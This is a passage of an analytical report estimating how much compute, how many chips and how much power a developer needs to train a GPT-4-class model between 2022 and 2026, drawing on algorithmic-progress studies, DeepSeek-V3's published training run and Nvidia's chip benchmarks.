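The two compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model, as expected, but neither helped. The supposedly compute-independent methods lost much of their advantage. The two model sizes differ by a factor of only about two, so the experiments can't show how any of these methods behaves in a run a million times larger, and they are weak support for the classification.

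If the classification is right, a developer with little compute sees less progress than the headline rates imply. Forethought illustrates this with the Gundlach results. If every run since 2017 had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, better methods would have made training 155 times more compute-efficient by 2025, instead of 21,400 times. Almost all of the 155-fold gain would have come from the original switch to the Transformer.

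But a small site can now do a large training run. At its measured speed, a single GB300 does about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 90 days, more than a thousand times the largest run in any of these experiments. Eight of them, about one server, would do about 10²³ in the same time, close to the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 21,400-fold saving. Scale dependence is therefore much less of a handicap for a developer with a rack of modern chips than for hobbyists and many university groups.

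Better methods could still favour the largest developers. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that some changes to a model's design, such as enlarging the model during training, reduce compute by a larger factor in larger runs. Such methods would help a company training at 10²⁷ FLOP more than someone trying to reach GPT-4's level. The estimates of yearly progress can't show how common these methods are. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods reduce compute by the same factor at every scale, and had too few frontier models of very different sizes to test that assumption.

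### Better data

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have practically the same architecture and training method as Meta's older Llama 2, yet perform far better. Millidge attributes this mainly to Alibaba training on much more text resembling the tasks used to test models, including large amounts of machine-written mathematics and code. Millidge offers this as an impression from experience and suggests testing it by training old and new recipes on both old and new data with the same compute.

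Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a test of this kind. They paired model recipes with public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together these would give a factor of 44, but the 2025 recipe on 2025 data was only about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 pair, a gain of 1.57-fold a year, so these savings overlap too.

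Comparing GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with a modern equivalent gives a similar rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy, matched GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original. The post roughly attributes this 600-fold fall in cost to cheaper hardware (6-fold), better use of the hardware (2.5-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold) and better data (8-fold). Only the last two reduce training compute, together by 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year.

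Both rates are well below the 6-fold to 9-fold a year at GPT-4's level. Patel and Han did not test machine-written data or material that companies commission from experts, and their benchmarks contain none of the coding and problem-solving tasks on which recent models have improved most. Epoch AI's essay on software progress reports that capabilities rose in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that, but methods that help only at larger scale can't. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that either explanation fully accounts for the measured rates. One is that studies that tried to exclude distilled models also found very fast progress.

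Careful selection of data may help small models most. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can absorb almost everything and needs the volume. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering helps less as scale increases, until it is better not to filter at all. If so, a small developer gains more from filtering than a large one does. That advantage may not extend to paying experts to write new material. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of Scale AI and of Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, at around $1 billion each, most of it from big AI developers.

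### Distillation, post-training and longer reasoning

Distillation can save more compute than any recent change in architecture. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% of the compute.

As with other distilled models, the 3% leaves out the stronger model's compute. That is reasonable when sizing the site of a developer who can use somebody else's model. A developer who had to train the stronger model first would need a site large enough for that, and distillation would save compute only when the developer wanted a second model that took less compute to train. Much machine-written training data also depends on a stronger model's uncounted compute, because developers often use such a model to generate it.

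Post-training adds capability with comparatively little compute. Epoch AI's essay lists individual techniques whose improvements would otherwise take 5 to 30 times as much pretraining. One of the most important is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in which the model attempts each problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is no successful behavior to strengthen. Forethought reports that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. It suspects that reinforcement learning is compute-dependent, though nobody has measured the saving at different scales. A small developer could get around the problem by starting from a downloaded model instead of its own.

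A model can also improve by reasoning for longer, without more training, as gpt-oss-20b did. A small developer can benefit in the same way if its model reasons well enough and it has few users to serve.

### How much compute it takes to find improvements

Copying a method takes less compute than discovering it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, and about half with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, so even an improvement that helps mainly in large training runs can be discovered in small ones.

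These figures cover only the experiments in each published paper. They leave out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, which can take much more compute. According to Epoch AI's essay, Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good in small runs and fail in large ones. But Barnett points out that researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully.

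The compute needed to develop new methods is also growing. Among methods that needed a significant amount, it rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, a typical one developed in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, several times what OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-20b. Developing one new method could then take more compute than training a GPT-4-class model with existing methods.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that large developers have an advantage because the most valuable methods may look useless in small tests. Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though only a few groups can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson, who worked on the study by Sanderson and colleagues, replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens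 or hundreds of H100s. A developer with that many chips could train a model that roughly matches GPT-4 on benchmarks, but would be slow to invent better training methods.

### Developers cut off from other people's work

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates progress that all developers share from know-how specific to one company. The two contributed about equally to reducing the size of the smallest model that could reach a given benchmark score. If the same split applied to training compute, and the requirement fell tenfold a year for the best developers, it would fall about 3.2-fold (√10) a year for a developer with only the shared progress. This is only an illustration, because the paper measures model size, not training compute.

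A developer that also lost access to stronger models would fall further behind, since it couldn't distil them or use them to write training data. It could still run its own experiments, but on a small site these would compete with training for the same chips. Even companies that can read everything others publish still spend on experiments, as MiniMax and Z.ai do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that large developers copy small ones too.

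Few developers are cut off in this way, because so much is public. The recipes and text collections that Patel and Han tested are open to anyone, including the 2025 versions. DeepSeek and Meta have described their training methods in detail. Many developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model of October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, only six to seven months behind the best closed models on a combined score for cyberattack and defence skills.

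Open weights also make distillation harder to prevent. A developer that distils Claude has to send its questions to Anthropic, which can spot unusual traffic, as it says it did with MiniMax. A developer that downloads an open-weight model can question it unnoticed on its own chips, even if the publisher later withdraws the model. Restricting publication would slow a small developer's access to later improvements, but the developer could still use the existing open models that are well ahead of GPT-4.

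## DeepSeek-V3, trained on 2,048 chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, 21 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. It pretrained the model in under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, at a site that probably drew about 3 MW. The run used about a sixth as much compute as GPT-4's training, and V3 beat GPT-4 on some tests and roughly matched it on others. DeepSeek also disclosed the chips and hours it used, the amount of training data and its methods, which OpenAI has never done for GPT-4.

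### The run

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses about 37 billion on each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the chip-hours for each stage and prices them at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Dividing the chip-hours by 2,048 gives the time each stage would take on the whole cluster.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 2,048 chips |
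|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million | 54 days |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million | 2.4 days |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million | 2.4 hours |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million | 57 days |

The $5.576 million total is what renting the chips for the final run would have cost. DeepSeek notes that this excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

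The published hours probably leave out stoppages too. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek staff, reports a measured speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, which is the time implied by the chip-hours, leaving no time for stoppages. If the H800s had failed as often as Meta's H100s, the run would have had about 50 unexpected interruptions. Meta lost less than 10% of its time to stoppages, and a similar loss would have lengthened DeepSeek's run by up to six days.

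An H800 does AI arithmetic as fast as an H100. If it also draws as much power, 2,048 of them need about 3.3 MW, and pretraining used about 4.2 gigawatt-hours of electricity, less than a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B used. The chips fill 256 servers. With one server per air-cooled rack and 3 square metres per rack, the computer hall would cover about 770 square metres.

Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion FLOP per token, which gives a training compute of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token gives only 3.3 × 10²⁴, mainly because it leaves out part of the attention calculation.

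### How DeepSeek worked around the H800

Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the export controls the United States imposed in October 2022. Allen told a committee of the US House of Representatives, in *Written Testimony*, that the controls covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and link speed. Nvidia kept the H100's speed at AI arithmetic but cut the bandwidth between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 GB/s. Nvidia launched the H800 in March 2023, according to TechRadar's *A look at the unbelievable Nvidia GPU that powers DeepSeek's AI*. The United States banned exports of the H800 to China later that year, but the South China Morning Post reports that DeepSeek and its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had stockpiled the chip.

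DeepSeek's network design could connect up to 16,384 chips. Zhao and colleagues say the company deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". The small cluster was therefore at least partly forced on DeepSeek.

The chips had more than enough memory. At 80 GB each, they had 164 TB in total, about 20 times the 8 TB needed to hold V3 during training. DeepSeek's challenge was to reduce the amount of calculation and keep the slower links from delaying the chips.

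**Mixture of experts.** This saved the most calculation. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, each token goes to 8 of 256 specialised experts and to one expert that all tokens share. Zhao and colleagues compare the FLOP per token with those of two models that use every parameter:

| Model | Parameters | FLOP per training token |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 250 billion |
| Qwen 72B | 72 billion | 394 billion |
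| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 2,448 billion |

If too many tokens go to the same experts, the chips holding those experts fall behind and the others wait. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable score that affects only where tokens go. After each training step, the software lowered the scores of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones.

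**Compressed attention.** To relate a new token to earlier ones, a model keeps a record of each earlier token in every layer. V3 stores this record as 576 numbers and rebuilds the rest when needed. At two bytes per number and 61 layers, that is 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. This helps mostly when running the model, because training doesn't keep such records from one token to the next. During training, DeepSeek saves memory by keeping the compressed values and recalculating the full ones on the backward pass. Together with other savings, this let DeepSeek avoid tensor parallelism, which would have been slow on the H800's links.

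V3 does most of its matrix multiplications in FP8. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up FP8 products, and in one of DeepSeek's tests this caused errors of nearly 2%. DeepSeek's code therefore moves the partial sums into FP32 after every 128 multiplications. In trials on models of 16 and 230 billion parameters, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

**Communication.** Mixture of experts reduces calculation but requires more communication between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Without further measures, communication would have taken about as long as calculation.

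DeepSeek put 32 of each layer's experts on each server and limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slow network between servers once for each server it uses, and the faster links inside that server pass copies to the right chips. This cuts the worst case from eight crossings to four. Sending the tokens out in FP8 instead of BF16 halves the outbound traffic again.

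DeepSeek also wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that overlaps much of the remaining communication with calculation. It cuts each batch into pieces and feeds them into the model from both ends, so a chip can calculate on one piece while it exchanges data for another. However, about 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each H800 handle communication instead of calculation, and the chips were still idle for about 2 seconds of each 20-second step.

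Each H800 delivered 385 to 432 trillion FLOP/s (39–44% of its 16-bit peak), depending on how the attention calculation is counted. Meta got about the same from H100s with full-speed links. DeepSeek probably gained about as much speed from FP8 as it lost to the slower links and extra traffic. The export controls on link speed therefore required a good deal of engineering from DeepSeek, but not many more chips.

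Josephson compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 11 times as many chip-hours. The chips ran at about the same speed and the two models trained on similar numbers of tokens, so nearly all of the difference comes from Llama using ten times as many FLOP per token.

### Scores against GPT-4 and its successors

DeepSeek compared V3 with the leading models of 2024 in its own tests, with the same limit on answer length for every model. All scores are percentages.

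| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 51.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 24.5 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 17.1 |

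V3 was strongest in mathematics and weaker on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions in English. DeepSeek attributes the low SimpleQA score to spending more of V3's training tokens on Chinese, and V3 beat GPT-4o on a Chinese version of the test, 64.8% to 59.3%.

The table does not include the original GPT-4, which DeepSeek compared directly with V3 only on Arena-Hard. In that test, a later OpenAI model picks the better of two answers to a difficult request. It picked V3's answer over the March 2023 GPT-4's about 86% of the time. Models used as judges tend to rate longer answers higher, however, and DeepSeek reported a correction for length only on a different test.

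On the older tests OpenAI reported when it released GPT-4, the two models are much closer. Before post-training, V3 scored 87.1% on MMLU against GPT-4's 86.4%, and 89.0% against 80.9% on DROP, a reading test. GPT-4 did slightly better on the programming test HumanEval (67.0% against 65.2%) and clearly better on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to an everyday description (95.3% against 88.9%). The companies ran these tests separately, so small differences mean little.

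V3 probably also has about as much factual knowledge as GPT-4. Li's fitted line suggests that this takes 600 billion parameters, and V3 has slightly more.

### What V3 implies about the rate of progress

GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 6.4 times as much as V3. Spread over the 21 months between the two releases, that is a fall of 2.9-fold a year. The result changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Yearly fall in compute |
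|---|---|
| V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 21 months after GPT-4 | 2.9-fold |
| V3 took 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as Zhao and colleagues count it | 2.7-fold |
| 28 months passed, from the end of GPT-4's training in August 2022 | 2.2-fold |
| Matching V3 with GPT-4's methods would have taken twice GPT-4's compute | 4.3-fold |

The 2.9-fold rate is a lower bound only if V3 was a better model than GPT-4. It is fair to call it better at mathematics and at answering users, but the evidence from older tests is mixed. V3 also wasn't an attempt to match GPT-4 with as little compute as possible. Smaller models later matched GPT-4 with much less, which is why estimates based on benchmarks alone are 6-fold to 9-fold a year.

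Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B instead would give a fall in compute of about 350-fold a year, because Llama used 11.5 times as much compute and was released only five months earlier. Most of the difference in compute comes from Meta's decision to use every parameter on every token, even though mixture-of-experts models were already well established.

The site shrank by more than the compute did because the H800s were faster than GPT-4's A100s. V3's pretraining took about 111,000 chip-days, compared with roughly 2.4 million for GPT-4. Lower compute accounts for a factor of 6.4 in that 21-fold drop, and faster chips for about 3.4. If DeepSeek had trained V3 for 95 days, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4, it would have needed about 1,170 H800s and 1.9 MW.

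### Disputes over the cost

Many news reports treated $5.6 million as the cost of developing V3. SemiAnalysis disputed this in early 2025, estimating that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in chips and had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, not all of them H100s. According to TechSpot, the estimate included 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. Heise's *DeepSeek* gives SemiAnalysis's total as about 60,000, including 10,000 older A100s.

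SemiAnalysis's figures are outside estimates, and DeepSeek has confirmed only some details. It acknowledged owning A100s in material published with a September 2025 *Nature* article about its reasoning model R1, and said it had used them for preparatory experiments on a smaller model. Large holdings would not contradict the technical report, which describes the chips used for one run. On SemiAnalysis's estimate, V3's cluster would be about 4% of the chips that DeepSeek could use.

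The compute used in earlier experiments matters more for the size of a site. DeepSeek's report describes several, including training runs of 16- and 229-billion-parameter models to test load balancing and a change to the training objective. The eight runs in these two comparisons used about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in total, roughly a tenth of V3's pretraining compute. The FP8 trials probably used about another 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The total must be higher, because the report describes only a few of DeepSeek's experiments.

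Denain and Wu found that final runs took 10–23% of research compute spending at three other companies. If the same was true of V3, the whole programme took about 12 to 29 million H800-hours. That would occupy 2,048 chips for 8 to 19 months, or 10,000 chips for two to four months.

DeepSeek's table includes V3's own post-training in the $5 million total, although Allen also criticises the figure for leaving post-training out. The total excludes the cost of developing the models that supplied the post-training examples. An internal version of R1 wrote V3's examples of reasoning, and an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote others for people to check. DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1, starting from V3, at about $294,000 on 512 H800s.

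In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen some evidence of distillation from its models and suspected DeepSeek was responsible. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models. DeepSeek replied in the *Nature* material that it had not deliberately put such outputs into V3's pretraining data. It said the data came from ordinary web pages, many of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly.

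Outsiders can't check either account without seeing the training data. If text from OpenAI's models did help V3, part of the 6.4-fold saving depended on compute that OpenAI had already used. But the web now contains far more machine-written text than it did in 2024, so later developers can get the same help without deliberately collecting such text.

### Similar runs since

V3 no longer looks like an exception. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took fewer chip-hours than V3, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super took less training compute. Several other developers have published details of large mixture-of-experts models. The table estimates the training compute of each of these models at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

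| Model | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Pretraining FLOP | Chips | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 H800s | 54 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2, July 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | – | – |
| Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | 675 billion (41 billion) | – | – | 3,000 H200s | – |
| Arcee's Trinity Large, January 2026 | 400 billion (13 billion) | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 B300s | 33 |
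| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 2026 | 284 billion (13 billion) | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | – | – |

Arcee, a small US company, trained Trinity Large on B300s, which are the same generation of chip as the GB300. Its figures imply about 230 trillion FLOP/s per chip, a seventh of what Nvidia measured for the GB300 on DeepSeek-V3. Trinity Large uses only about 3% of its parameters on each token, so its chips must move more data per calculation, and a 33-day training run will include some lost time. Even so, a small developer probably won't reach Nvidia's speed on a first attempt.

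DeepSeek later used its efficiency gains to train one model with less compute than V3 and another with more. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Flash beat V3.2, a successor to V3, on most benchmarks when both were compared before post-training. V4-Flash took about a quarter less pretraining compute than V3 and has fewer than half as many parameters. At the speed V3's cluster achieved, pretraining on the same 2,048 H800s would take about 41 days for V4-Flash and about 160 days for V4-Pro.

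DeepSeek claims that V4-Flash, when it reasons at length, does about as well on reasoning tests as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The company says V4-Flash does worse than V4-Pro on knowledge tests, because it is smaller, and on the hardest tasks that involve using tools over many steps.

These compute figures leave out post-training, which has become much more elaborate. V3's post-training would have taken less than three hours on its cluster. For V4, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then distilled the specialists into a single model.

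## Estimates for a GPT-4-class model from 2022 to 2026

In 2022, OpenAI reportedly needed about 25,000 A100s and 20 MW to train GPT-4. In late 2026, a developer could repeat that training run in 90 days with about 1,640 GB300s and 3.5 MW. Matching GPT-4's abilities without repeating the run would probably take one or two racks. The estimate for repeating the run is accurate to within a factor of about two. The estimate for matching GPT-4's abilities could be wrong by a factor of six or more in either direction, because it depends on how much improvements in algorithms and data have reduced the training compute.

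### The same run on newer chips

A site must average 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to do 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). The table shows the chips and megawatts this requires, calculated with the sizing identity. Speeds are in trillion FLOP/s per chip.

| Chip | Delivered speed | Chips | Power per chip | Facility power | Racks | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 108 | 25,000 | 950 W | 19–24 MW | about 2,000 | Leaked chip count |
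| H100 | 338 | 8,000 | 1,590–1,875 W | 13–15 MW | 1,000 | Nvidia's claim |
| GB200 | 1,350 | 2,000 | 2,000 W | 4 MW | 28 | Nvidia's claim, 2024 |
| GB200 | 1,276 | 2,100 | 2,000 W | 4.2 MW | 30 | Nvidia's measurement, 2026 |
| GB300 | 1,648 | 1,640 | 2,100 W | 3.5 MW | 23 | Nvidia's measurement |
| Rubin | 3,100–3,450 | 780–860 | 2,500 W | 2.0–2.2 MW | 11–12 | Test speeds relative to Blackwell |
| Rubin | 5,100 | 530 | 2,500 W | 1.3 MW | 8 | Nvidia's projection |

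The speeds in the first three rows are calculated from the chip counts, so they aren't independent evidence. The low figure for GPT-4's power is Epoch AI's, and the high one comes from the method of Pilz and colleagues.

Huang's 2024 claim of 2,000 Blackwell chips has held up better than early results suggested. With the first GB200 software, the run would have needed about 4,500 chips. Nvidia's *Performance Summary*, which lists training speeds with the company's August 2026 software, gives 1,276 trillion FLOP/s for the same chip on DeepSeek-V3. At that speed, the run would need about 2,100 chips, so better software alone closed nearly all of the gap.

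The same table lists the GB300 at 1,635 trillion FLOP/s on DeepSeek-V3 in an 8-bit format, almost exactly its record speed, so Nvidia probably set the record in 8-bit arithmetic too. Switching to FP4 might speed the run up further, but FP4 sped up Nvidia's software by only 2–4% on Nemotron 3 Super.

The GB300's power figure is less certain than its speed. Introl's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and B300* (2025) lists the chip at 1,400 W. Applying the multiplier that Pilz and colleagues use for every chip would give about 3,100 W per chip, including overhead, and 5.1 MW for the site. But 72 chips at 1,400 W use about 100 kW of a 140 kW rack, which leaves much less overhead than their multiplier includes, so 3.5 MW is the better estimate.

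A real training run also supports the fall in power between the first two generations. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 8.2 MW to train Nemotron-4 340B, released in June 2024. That is nearly as much computation as OpenAI used for GPT-4, at less than half the power, though a longer run could explain part of the difference.

### The same abilities from less compute

The next table uses the same GB300 and measured speed but less training compute. Three of its rows apply yearly rates of algorithmic progress for three years, roughly the time from GPT-4's release to early 2026.

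| Training compute | FLOP | Cut from GPT-4 | GB300s for a 90-day run | Time on one rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | – | 1,640 | 5.6 years |
| DeepSeek-V3's | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 times | 260 | 320 days |
| Threefold fall a year | 7.8 × 10²³ | 27 times | 61 | 76 days |
| Magic's claim | 1.6 × 10²³ | 133 times | 12 | 16 days |
| Sixfold fall a year | 9.7 × 10²² | 216 times | 8 | 9 days |
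| Tenfold fall a year | 2.1 × 10²² | 1,000 times | 2 | 2 days |

Multiplying the hardware gain by the compute saving does not double count. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* cites early work by Whitfill suggesting that the gains from higher utilisation and lower precision are substantial but smaller than the FLOP savings.

DeepSeek-V3's row is the most reliable of the lower rows because DeepSeek published details of the run. It still slightly understates the number of chips, because the 3.3 × 10²⁴ figure leaves out part of the attention calculation. At 6,288 tokens a second per GB300, the rate in Nvidia's table, DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 300 chips. Four racks would finish the run in about 95 days.

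In the lower rows, memory sets the number of chips. A model with 600 billion parameters, roughly what Li's results suggest GPT-4's factual knowledge requires, needs at least 25 GB300s to fit in memory during training. The threefold row needs 61 chips for speed, so memory doesn't matter there. The sixfold row needs only 8 for speed, so a developer who wanted that much knowledge would have to use 25 and would finish in about 27 days instead of 90. At a tenfold yearly fall, the same 25 chips would finish in six days. A model with 1.8 trillion parameters, GPT-4's reported size, needs 75 chips, so memory would set the limit even in the threefold row.

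A developer who cares only about exam scores can train a model of about 20 billion parameters, which fits on one GB300, so the estimated facility can keep shrinking almost to a single chip. The tenfold row, however, goes well beyond any documented result. To train gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI used about twelve times the compute in that row.

Magic's row covers only pretraining, and the comparison is with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is much stronger than GPT-4. GPT-4's base model isn't public, so nobody outside OpenAI can place it on Magic's curve. Models with the same loss can also differ in ability. After a short period of reinforcement learning, Magic's model solved 31% of a private set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Magic presumes its rivals used far more reinforcement learning, which may explain much of that gap. But a Magic model with ten times the pretraining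 compute reached 72% after a similarly short period.

### Comparisons with other estimates

Lee calculated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site, then the largest, could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. Lee divided the site's 16-bit computing power by GPT-4's estimated training compute, so the figure reflects better chips and a bigger site but not algorithmic progress.

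Epoch AI lists the site at 370,000 H100-equivalents from October 2025. Split evenly among the 70 runs that Lee expects in 90 to 100 days, that is about 5,300 H100-equivalents per run, a third fewer than Huang's 8,000 H100s. For Lee's figure to be right, the chips would have to deliver about half of their FP16 peak. That would be high for H100s, but the GB200 reaches 51% of its FP16 peak in Nvidia's latest measurement, because most of its arithmetic runs in 8 bits. At 35% utilisation, the site could do about 16 runs a month.

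The number of possible runs rises quickly as sites grow. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis-area site, would have 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. By Lee's method, that would allow about 68 runs a month. Lee expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be able to run over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

*Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, an online post from around early 2024, is one of the few estimates of algorithmic progress built up from individual improvements. It estimates what OpenAI would need to train a model as capable as GPT-3 with the methods of that time. OpenAI trained the original on 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days, using 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP at a utilisation of just under 20%. The post assigns a range to each improvement, draws random values from the ranges and multiplies them.

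| Improvement since GPT-3 | Assumed saving |
|---|---|
| Refinements to the Transformer | 1.25–6 times |
| Mixture of experts | 1.25–5 times |
| OpenAI's unpublished methods | 1.5–13 times |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 1.5–4.5 times |
| Better data | 1–6 times |
| Higher utilisation and lower precision | 1.7–3.3 times |

The median result is a 170-fold cut in the FLOP needed for training. The last row doesn't reduce FLOP, but including it gives a 414-fold cut in hardware, measured by the chips' peak speed. With a 170-fold saving, training a model to GPT-3's level would take about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which two GB300s could do in about a week.

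The saving in FLOP averages about 3.6-fold a year over the four years since GPT-3. At that rate, GPT-4's requirement would fall by a factor of 47 in three years, which is between the threefold and sixfold rows. The estimate excludes training data written by GPT-4, which would have made the saving larger for a later developer.

The estimate rests heavily on judgement. Its writer isn't an AI engineer and had almost no evidence for the unpublished methods, which have the widest range. The writer lowered several ranges to allow for overlap and for gains that shrink at scale, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that overlap can be severe. A reader replied that improvements other than mixture of experts had given only about a 6-fold saving since GPT-3. Including the post's average of 2.5-fold for mixture of experts brings the saving to about 15-fold over four years, or twofold a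 year, not counting any gain from better data.

Unlike either calculation, the nanochat project retrained an old model. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 Google chips for a week in 2019, while nanochat beat its score on a set of standard tests after training on eight H100s for just over three hours (Willison, 2026). That is about 220 times fewer chip-hours in seven years, or a 2.2-fold reduction per year, including the gain from faster chips. The rate may be low because GPT-2 was too small to benefit from methods that work best in large runs.

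### Which input matters most

The rate of algorithmic progress has by far the largest effect on the number of chips needed. The table shows how much that number changes when one input moves across its plausible range and the others stay the same.

| Input | Range | Effect on number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in compute, over three years | 3-fold to 10-fold | 37 times |
| Delivered speed of a GB300-class chip | 230 to 1,648 trillion FLOP/s | 7 times |
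| Length of the run | 90 days to 8.6 months | 2.9 times |
| Chip generation | GB300 or Rubin | 1.9 times |

The range for algorithmic progress could be much wider. Anson Ho's 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold a year would compound to between 8-fold and 125,000-fold over three years. The upper end is unrealistic, because 50-fold progress is much less plausible for three years in a row than for one. Published runs such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-20b are better guides than any yearly rate.

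The speed a chip delivers depends on the AI model, so it matters more than the chip's specifications suggest. Nvidia's August 2026 figures for the GB300's speed vary by more than a factor of two across models, even though Nvidia tuned the software itself. The last column uses each speed to estimate the size of the facility needed to complete 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

| Model trained | Trillion FLOP/s per GB300 | Chips for GPT-4's compute |
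|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,635 | 1,650 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1,281 | 2,100 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,077 | 2,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 748 | 3,600 |

GPT-4 reportedly used 2 of its 16 experts on each token, a much larger share than DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses. Its chips would therefore do more calculation for each value they exchanged, so a speed near the top of the list is plausible. An inexperienced team could fall far below all of these speeds, as Arcee did with about 230 trillion FLOP/s per chip.

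The three cases below use GB300s and a 90-day run. They do not include stoppages, which would add a few per cent on clusters this small.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 9.7 × 10²² FLOP | 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Source of the compute figure | Sixfold fall for three years | Threefold fall for three years | DeepSeek-V3's published run |
| Trillion FLOP/s per chip | 1,029 | 1,077 | 748 |
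| GB300s | 12 | 93 | 570 |
| Racks | a sixth of one | 1.3 | 8 |
| Facility power | 0.025 MW | 0.2 MW | 1.2 MW |

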